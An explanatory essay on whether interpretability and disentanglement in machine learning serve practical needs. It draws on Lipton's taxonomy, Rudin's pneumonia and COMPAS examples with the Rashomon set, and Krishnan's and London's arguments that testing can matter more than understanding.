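# Interpretability and Disentanglement in Deep Learning: Do These Goals Serve Practical Needs?

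## What interpretability and disentanglement mean

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers discuss interpretability and disentanglement mostly in connection with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Such a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from that list. A representation is disentangled when separate parts of it encode the separate causes of the data, such as the colour and the shape of a photographed object. Ordinary training does nothing to make the numbers in a representation correspond to anything a person has a word for.

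*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses the example of a network that tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive" to show the limits of saliency maps, a common kind of explanation that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. The map would highlight the car, but it would not reveal whether the output depended on there being a car, on the car being red or on the car being sporty. Nobody could therefore use it to work out how the network would treat a blue sports car or a red van. Interpreting the classifier would mean finding out which of these properties the output depended on. Disentangling its representation would mean encoding colour in some of the numbers and the type of vehicle in others, so that repainting the car would change only the colour numbers.

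A credit model looks quite different. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, on inputs such as the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio, and their numbers of late payments and of accounts in good standing. FICO cuts each quantity into ranges, and a person either falls in a range or does not. A logistic regression then computes

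log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where p is the estimated probability that the person repays, each x is 1 or 0 depending on whether the person falls in that range, each w is a fixed weight and b is a constant. Interpreting this model seems easy, since anyone can look up the weight on a given number of late payments. FICO's own technical report cites interpretability as a motive for choosing the method.

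Disentangling applies less obviously here, because the model has no learned code and works directly from its inputs. But at least one input, the debt ratio, combines what people owe with what their lenders allow them to owe. Someone who owes $2,000 against a limit of $4,000 can lower the ratio from 50% to 25% by persuading the lender to double the limit. Lipton points out that credit-seekers do raise their scores this way, without changing their spending or becoming better able to pay a debt. A disentangled version of the model would take the amount owed and the limit as separate inputs.

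### Kinds of interpretability

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several ideas. He first distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding the mechanism by which a model works. Post-hoc explanation is information about a model's outputs that someone extracts afterwards, usually without making the mechanism easier to understand. He then divided transparency by whether a person understands the whole model, its individual parts, or the procedure that trained it.

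A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A linear model with a few inputs meets this definition. What counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. It is also unclear whether the person must be able to follow the whole model or only the calculations for one input. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, may contain a huge number of questions but use only a few for any single input, so it can be easy to run by hand even when it is hard to understand as a whole.

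Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that corresponds to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is therefore not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no comparable guarantee. Such a guarantee is useful, but we can have it without knowing what any particular weight means. Because a model can have one kind of transparency and lack another, Lipton doubts that linear models as a class are more interpretable than deep networks.

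People have none of these properties. Nobody can step through the computations in a doctor's brain, and the reasons doctors give for a diagnosis are post-hoc explanations. A network's output can be explained in a similar way. Lipton describes a classifier whose classification of a tumour is accompanied by examples of other tumours that produce similar internal activations in the network. A doctor may find these examples informative without learning how the network classified the tumour.

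Explanations produced after the fact may be plausible but wrong. In one system that Lipton discusses, one model plays a game and a separate model describes its strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, which rewards sounding like a human player whether or not the account matches what the first model computed. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation describes what the model did.

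### Factors of variation

The standard account of disentanglement comes from *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012; journal version 2013). They note that the success of a learning algorithm depends heavily on how the data is represented, and conjecture that this is because some representations hide the underlying causes of the data, called factors of variation, more than others do. The factors behind an image, for instance, include the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. These factors interact, as when one object's shadow falls on another and creates the illusion of an edge. A disentangled representation separates the factors.

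Bengio and colleagues describe this goal without giving a formula. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the model that most later work assumes. An observation x, such as an image, is drawn from a distribution p(x | z), where the factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) are independent, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). A network receives only x and computes a representation r(x). The representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one dimension of r(x), or a small group of dimensions. Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement has no agreed formal definition and that researchers have therefore proposed many measures of it.

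Marconato and colleagues work with a stricter version, which they take from earlier research on causality. Write G for the factors and M for the network's representation. M is disentangled if for every dimension Mⱼ there is some factor Gᵢ such that

p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = g)) = p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = g, all other factors = h))

for every choice of g and h. The "do" means that someone sets the factor by intervention instead of waiting to observe it. In words: once Gᵢ is fixed, forcing the other factors to any values at all makes no difference to Mⱼ. An advantage of this version is that the factors need not be statistically independent. If most of the sports cars in a photo collection happen to be red, colour and body type are correlated in the data, yet repainting a car still does nothing to its body. Correlations of this kind are presumably the normal case outside artificial datasets.

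Disentangling differs from invariance, a much older engineering goal with which it is easily confused. An invariant feature does not respond to some kind of variation. For example, a face detector may give the same output wherever the face appears in the picture. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) illustrates the difference with the task of recognising facial expressions, where the person's identity is irrelevant but may well dominate the pixels. An invariant representation would discard identity, while a disentangled one would represent identity and expression separately, so that it could be used to recognise either. Bengio and colleagues prefer to keep the information because it is often hard to know beforehand which factors a task will need, and because the same representation may be used for several tasks. They recommend disentangling as many factors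 as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

### Where the two goals meet and part

Decomposability links interpretability and disentanglement. If each dimension of a network's code carries one factor, it seems a person could label the dimensions ("colour", "lighting", "pose") and read the code from those labels. Many researchers treat this as close to a definition. Locatello and colleagues list interpretability among the promised benefits of disentangled representations, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that favours interpretable models, counts supervised and unsupervised disentanglement as two of the field's ten main technical challenges.

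*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) provides some quantitative support for a link, though it is weaker than it looks. The paper examines recommender systems, which suggest items such as films and books based on a user's history. Across its models and four datasets, disentanglement correlated with an interpretability score at between 0.51 and 0.95. To compute both scores, Dervishaj and colleagues trained one classifier per factor (roughly, a taste for some category of item) to predict from a user's representation whether that factor applied to the user. They then recorded which dimensions each classifier relied on. Disentanglement is high when each dimension matters for few factors. The interpretability score is high when different classifiers rely on different dimensions, and on only a few of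 them. These properties are nearly the same and are measured from the same classifiers, so we would expect a strong correlation whether or not people could make sense of the dimensions. Dervishaj and colleagues also caution that a readable representation does not necessarily make the whole model or its recommendations readable.

A code can satisfy the definition of disentanglement and still mean nothing to a reader. Suppose the floor in a set of artificial images comes in ten hues, and one dimension of the code depends only on the floor's hue but numbers the hues in a scrambled order. This satisfies the definition, but someone who watched the number jump about as the floor went from red through orange to yellow would have trouble guessing what it stood for. Marconato and colleagues argue more generally that disentanglement is not enough. They regard a representation as interpretable only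 if a particular person can transfer their own names to it. This requires a property they call alignment, which is strictly stronger than disentanglement. The available names depend on the person, so an explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" even though the patient wouldn't understand it.

The factors may also lack names. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the factors that generated the data from concepts, which are the factors that people perceive and can label. The two coincide in an artificial dataset, because a programmer built the images from named parts. In most practical settings, nobody knows the true generating process, and annotators can only label what they see. Even if a network perfectly separated the true factors behind a collection of medical scans, radiologists might not recognise any of them. Training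 alone also does not determine which factors a network learns. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) notes that if a network only has to reconstruct its data, infinitely many disentangled codes are possible, with no guarantee that the one it learns will be interpretable or useful.

The opposite case, a readable model with entangled inputs, is probably more common. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts the risk of flu, with vaccination as one of its inputs. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is probably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often and also catch flu more easily, so without a separate input for vulnerability, the weight on vaccination combines the effects of both. The weight is easy to read, but a careless reader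 who sees a positive one will conclude that vaccines cause flu. FICO's debt ratio is a milder example of the same problem.

### Three ways of wanting them

People may want an interpretable model or a disentangled representation for the understanding itself, as a proxy for usefulness across many tasks, or for one specific use. They rarely say which, and FICO's appeal to interpretability, as Lipton reports it, would fit any of the three.

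Scientists often want to understand how something works for its own sake, before anyone has a use for the answer. Lipton mentions a related but weaker motive, that a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. But a reassuring explanation would put them equally at ease if it were false. If the goal is understanding, the explanation must at least be faithful to the model, whether or not it improves anyone's predictions or decisions.

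Researchers often treat disentanglement as a stand-in for usefulness on tasks they have not yet chosen. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes disentangling the underlying factors as "almost like pre-solving any possible task" for which the data are relevant. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues advise keeping as much information as is practical. Interpretability often plays a similar role. Lipton observes that people ask for it when they care about something they cannot write down as a formula for the model to optimise. An employer who wants a hiring algorithm to take account of ethics and the law as well as productivity has no equation for ethics, so they ask for an interpretable algorithm in the hope that a person reading it will notice if something is wrong. The claim that either property is useful in general covers many uses, most of them unspecified, so one successful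 application does little to establish it.

A claim that a model is interpretable is easier to check when it names a use. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical image classifier whose training data contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on test images from the same collection. To catch this fault, an engineer needs to find out whether colour alone determines the output. An explanation might reveal that, but so might testing the classifier on a photograph of an orange. An explanation method is worth using only if it does better than this simpler check, which is its baseline.

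The same article also considers rejected loan applicants. Someone who plans to reapply needs to know which changes would have led to approval, while someone who wants to contest a false premise behind the decision needs to know which facts the lender relied on. The lender uses the model to predict who will repay, and an explanation that helps applicants can make those predictions less accurate. If applicants learn that their debt ratio counted against them, some will ask for a higher credit limit, which improves the ratio without making them more likely to repay.

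## The case for models that people can read

If people could read a lender's model, a rejected applicant could look up the reason for the decision, and nobody would need to build an explanation afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models should be the norm wherever decisions have serious consequences, as in bail, parole, medicine and credit. She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model, or black box, and then building a second model to explain it. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She gives no single definition of a readable model because she thinks each field needs its own. For tables of data, she mostly means a model with few terms, since people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once.

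### Why an added explanation must be wrong somewhere

If an explanation reproduced the black box perfectly for every possible input, we could throw away the black box and use the explanation, so a readable model would have been available all along. An explanation that is simpler than the black box therefore has to differ from it somewhere. As Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misleads in the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell which kind of case they are looking at.

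A model can also match another model's outputs while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this does not follow. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear approximation could put weight on race even if COMPAS never used it.

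The argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason, that they don't help someone who must combine the model's output with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission, which they would see if they could read the model.

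### The pneumonia model

The best-known example in favour of Rudin's position comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

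Another model in the project learned explicit rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the project's doctors thought people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. But the project wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, and a model that sent asthmatic patients home as low-risk would deprive them of the care that had reduced their risk.

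The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the networks because they could not find out what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. They used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

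Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. Because the model only adds these contributions, a doctor can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and 10 pairs, so there were 56 plots in all. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The AUC scores were as follows.

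| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison includes no neural network, but Caruana says the additive model is as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best networks from the 1990s.

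The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its asthma graph showed this clearly. A doctor could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every graph on zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The original project had not noticed either problem. Risk also appeared to fall above the age of 100, where there were hardly any patients. In later slides, Caruana (2022) fixes this by not letting the age curve fall.

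This is good evidence that readable models make errors easier to find, but not that they make fewer errors, since the rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned the asthma pattern. The rules also failed to reveal the problem with chest pain, so reading one model is an unreliable way to find out what another has learned. Repairing the model requires medical knowledge that the data do not contain. Hospitals had treated most of the asthmatic patients aggressively, so a doctor can't learn from the records how high to set the risk for asthmatics who are sent home. The edited model might well score worse on the old test data. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should prefer the unedited version.

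The readmission model is only loosely readable. Each term has a meaning of its own, but there are more than 4,000 of them, too many for anyone to work through by hand, so the model is not simulatable in Lipton's sense. Caruana and colleagues explain its predictions by showing the six terms that add most to a given patient's risk.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example from criminal justice is much smaller. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

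1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long. CORELS instead calculates the best score that any extension of a partial list could achieve, and abandons the partial list if a better complete one already exists. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same candidate rules does better on the training data.

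Angelino and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly learning lists from nine tenths of the data and checking them on the rest. The lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, which Rudin says needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error.

Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists only make predictions and should not be used to set policy, partly because the lists ignore the difference in harm between false alarms and missed cases. Still, the list's faults are easy to argue about. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and anyone who thinks this is unfair can point to the rule responsible.

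COMPAS is a slightly awkward comparison for Rudin's argument because experts designed it by hand, and she thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from using a secret model, but it doesn't test whether a complicated model would be more accurate. Two other results bear more directly on complexity. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists matched random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the same data. In 2018, FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on FICO's data, and that her team won a prize with an additive model.

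Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. Both proposals would shift the work of looking for a readable model onto the people who profit from the black box. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computation and expertise to build.

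### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin doesn't claim that nature is simple. Her explanation for the success of readable models is that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

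R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the amount of extra error we are willing to tolerate. The argument is that if a great many different models are nearly as good as the best, at least one of them is probably simple.

As a toy example, suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are accurate and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the whole set, the chance that at least one of them is accurate is above 99%. If only 0.1% of models were accurate, we would need about 5,000 simple ones for the same confidence.

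Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample and might all be bad. Their main theorem therefore replaces the assumption of random scattering with two conditions. Similar models must have similar errors, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set guarantees a larger number of simple and accurate models. That at least one exists follows almost directly from the conditions, because the most accurate model must have a simple model close to it, and that simple model must be nearly as accurate. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and datasets.

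They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public tabular datasets. They ran logistic regression, a single decision tree, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on each one. To estimate the size of the Rashomon set, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data and counted a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the best. Wherever the Rashomon set was relatively large, all five methods performed within about five points of one another and did about as well on new data as on the training data.

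The methods also sometimes agreed when the estimated set was small. This weakens a rule of thumb that *Interpretable Machine Learning* draws from the same research, which is to run many algorithms and treat similar results as a sign that a simple model may exist. The rule still seems sensible as an easy first step. If logistic regression or a small tree is among the methods that do well, the search may already be over. But the five-point margin is generous, and a hospital might not consider a loss of that size negligible.

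### The price in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues write that there is often a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility, while Rudin calls it a myth that there must be one. They disagree less than it sounds. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of prior offences. She also thinks comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of readable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

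Flexibility can also reduce accuracy when conditions change. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare a linear model with a flexible one that has perfectly learned an additional nonlinear pattern, gₛ, in one hospital. In a new hospital, where the nonlinear pattern is gₜ, the difference in their average squared errors is

error(flexible) − error(linear) = ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩

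where ‖gₛ‖² is the average of gₛ² and ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is the average product of the two patterns. The linear model wins if ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is less than half of ‖gₛ‖², or roughly if less than half of the old pattern carries over. The result assumes that the linear part of the relationship stays the same, and Lin and colleagues stress that linear models have no protection when it changes. The asthma pattern is a case in point. Logistic regression learned it too, and it would have failed as soon as hospitals began sending asthmatic patients home.

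Even for tables, recent results depend heavily on the choice of readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees 0.716, a difference that many users would accept. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974, but a decision tree scored 0.932. The paper's own method, a neural network that predicts from a learned dictionary of features, scored 0.955 there and came within 0.02 of boosted trees on six of the seven datasets. Such a network can be as readable as a short rule list only if people can understand its features.

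*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) finds an even smaller loss of accuracy. It modifies TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the labels of known examples, with weights that users can see. Across 55 datasets, the readable versions averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, against 82.91% for a version with an ordinary final stage. The strongest form of TabICL, which combines several predictions, reached 83.33%. The weights let users see which examples counted towards a prediction, but not why the network treated those examples as similar, since it compares them using 512 learned numbers.

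*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tables and found that those that explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train. This agrees with what Rudin says about the effort of building readable models.

These results leave open whether the argument extends to images and text, where a single pixel or word means little. A short rule list over pixels would be useless. Rudin replies that people should first decide what a good explanation looks like in the relevant field and then build a network that has to reason that way. Bird experts, for instance, justify an identification by pointing to parts of the bird, so her group gives an image network an extra layer that stores typical parts from the training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes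 and chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities. It uses these comparisons to decide, so they are not an explanation added later. Rudin reports that the network is about as accurate as the original networks without the extra layer.

This answers the claim that image models can't be readable at all, but it makes only the last stage readable. The layers underneath, which nobody can read, still determine what counts as similar. If the network matches a bird's head to a stored head, a user does not know whether the match depends on the colour, the shape of the beak or the lighting. Saliency maps had the same problem with the red sports car.

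## The case that interpretability is not required

If nobody fully understands the most accurate network for reading X-rays, a hospital must either rely on it anyway or do without it. The philosophers Maya Krishnan and Alex John London both reject the kind of requirement found in the US government's strategic plan for AI research, which *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) quotes as stating that "Truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI". Krishnan thinks that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, which they could often get more directly. London thinks that in medicine, good evidence that something works matters more than an account of how it works.

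### Krishnan's argument

Krishnan (2020) begins *Against Interpretability* by objecting that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without a clear account of what the concept means, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, correctly defines it. The word then does little to help solve the problems that made people ask for interpretability.

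Lipton had made much the same complaint, but he concluded that researchers should say which property they mean. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, adds that supporters and critics of interpretability both go wrong by not settling on a definition. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* offers more precise terms. It separates training opacity, where experts can't say how the data produced the model's parameters, from inference opacity, where they can't say why an input leads to an output. The vagueness of the word is therefore an objection to a rule that medical AI must be "interpretable", but not to a rule that a nurse must be able to recompute a risk score by hand, since anyone can check whether a model meets the second rule.

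Krishnan's other argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition. People who object to a black box usually have a further aim, such as preventing discrimination or making sure they have good reason to act on the output. Interpreting the model is one way to pursue that aim. If we describe the problem as a lack of interpretability, we have already chosen the solution, and we may overlook better ones. The summary of her paper in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* recommends that people state their ethical and epistemic goals and stay open to a variety of tools.

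Interpretability seems unnecessary for detecting many cases of discrimination. An auditor who suspects that a lender's model treats women unfairly can compare its approvals and errors for men and women, or change the recorded sex on a batch of applications and run them again. Neither test requires looking inside the model. Inspecting its internals might even be less informative, because a model with no input for sex can still disadvantage women through other inputs that correlate with sex. The size of that effect depends on who applies, so the auditor needs the outcomes as well as the weights.

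But these tests only detect problems that somebody has thought to check for. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agree with Krishnan that not every system needs to be interpretable, and give postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Like Lipton, they say the need arises when people can't fully write down their aims. Uncertainty alone doesn't create this need. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason about it. By contrast, the people who built word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) encoded gender bias unintentionally and noticed it only afterwards. An auditor checking only for known problems could have missed it too.

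Krishnan's argument is therefore most convincing when we can turn the aim into a test beforehand. If we are worried about faults nobody has listed, reading the model gives us another way to look for them, though the people who read the pneumonia rules still missed the problem with chest pain.

Krishnan's point about justification is harder to assess because the people who use a model and the people it affects need different things. A high success rate may give a university good reason to use a model that predicts readiness for graduate school. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) suggests that a rejected applicant would probably still want an explanation. Krishnan could reply that a fresh review by a person would serve the applicant better, and that it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. This reply is reasonable if the applicant wants a correct decision, but not if they want to know what to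 change before applying again.

### London's argument from medicine

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, thinks that people who demand explanations are applying a standard from fields such as structural engineering, where engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. Doctors can rarely explain their treatments this well. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium has stabilised moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

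He also argues that plausible explanations have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the treated group had more cancers and more deaths than the control group. These cases show that a convincing mechanism is a poor substitute for a trial, though they don't show that explanations are useless.

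London would therefore treat a model somewhat like a drug. Its developers should specify the task it is for, validate it on several datasets from different settings, and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. He worries that when people can read a model, they will be tempted to go beyond its tested use. A doctor who knows that a model associates a negative cocaine test with readmission, for instance, still doesn't know how to prevent readmission. He thinks the asthma error also came from using a model for a question that couldn't be answered from its data.

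The comparison with drugs is incomplete, because a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can usually still explain why this patient should take it: it has helped others with the same diagnosis. If an opaque model supplies the diagnosis, the doctor may be unable to give even this reason. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes a similar objection, that medicine also involves relations between people and that opacity deprives patients of answers about their treatment. It suggests that a black box's deliberations can't count as reasons if nobody can follow or evaluate them. London could accept this and still say that most patients would rather have the more accurate diagnosis.

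### When a good record is enough

London's position resembles reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical algorithms more explicitly. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists their four grounds for relying on an algorithm:

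1. Its developers have verified and validated it.
2. They have checked whether its results are robust.
3. It has a history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
4. Experts have contributed their knowledge.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Jongsma think that even a reliable algorithm's output is rarely enough reason to make a diagnosis or prescribe a treatment, and that the physician still has to interpret it in light of the patient's situation.

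Grote mainly objects that the four conditions are too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma don't say how much validation is enough or how accurate a model must be. Their formal definition requires a reliable model to be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model could pass by being slightly better than a very bad predecessor. London's proposal is clearer on this point because he specifies standard care as the comparison.

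### The 2017 debate

Machine-learning researchers had already debated testing and understanding in December 2017, at the NIPS symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* in Long Beach. The question in *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) was whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not.

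According to a viewer's summary posted online after the debate, LeCun's main point was that testing is what matters in the end. He mentioned aspirin, as London later would, and compared testing models to clinical trials, which proceed in stages, beginning with animals, and stop if too many patients die or if the treatment is clearly succeeding. Caruana replied with the pneumonia model. In the viewer's words, he thought that faults in the testing "only show up if results are interpretable". LeCun conceded only that people have to be careful in testing.

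Caruana's claim, as the viewer reports it, is too strong, since a trial that let the model decide whom to admit would also have exposed its error about asthma, though by sending high-risk patients home. Testing the model on old records would have been safe, but those records contained the same misleading pattern. There are therefore good arguments both for inspecting a model before a trial, as Caruana wants, and for still holding the trial, as LeCun wants.

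LeCun took a similar view in another dispute at the same conference. Ali Rahimi of Google said in a talk that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that understanding is good, but that engineering inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. This dispute was mainly about why training methods work, which Lipton would call algorithmic transparency. Researchers could settle that question without being able to explain any particular diagnosis.

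### The black-box surgeon

In a popular thought experiment, you choose between an operation by a machine that cures 90% of patients but can't explain what it does and one by a human surgeon who cures 80%. Most people who accept these numbers will probably choose the machine. If so, they don't regard an explanation as a requirement that overrides everything else. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) mentions some evidence consistent with this. Members of citizens' juries were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

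The example works only if the figures tell you what would happen to you. Suppose they come from hospital records, and that the hospital usually gives the machine the easier cases:

| | Early-stage patients cured | Late-stage patients cured | All patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 760 of 800 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Surgeon | 245 of 250 (98%) | 555 of 750 (74%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

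The surgeon is the better choice for patients at either stage. The machine has the better overall record only because 80% of its patients were at an early stage. Understanding the machine's reasoning would not reveal the mistake of relying on that record, but knowing how the hospital assigned its patients would. A trial that assigned patients at random would remove the problem.

A randomised trial covers only the patients in it. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000 and always causes the machine to fail, a trial in which the machine treats 1,000 patients has about a 37% chance of including nobody with the condition. This is a weak objection to the machine as long as later patients resemble those in the trial, because the hidden fault could lower its cure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The objection becomes serious if the machine is used in a hospital where the condition is common,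 or if you know that you have it.

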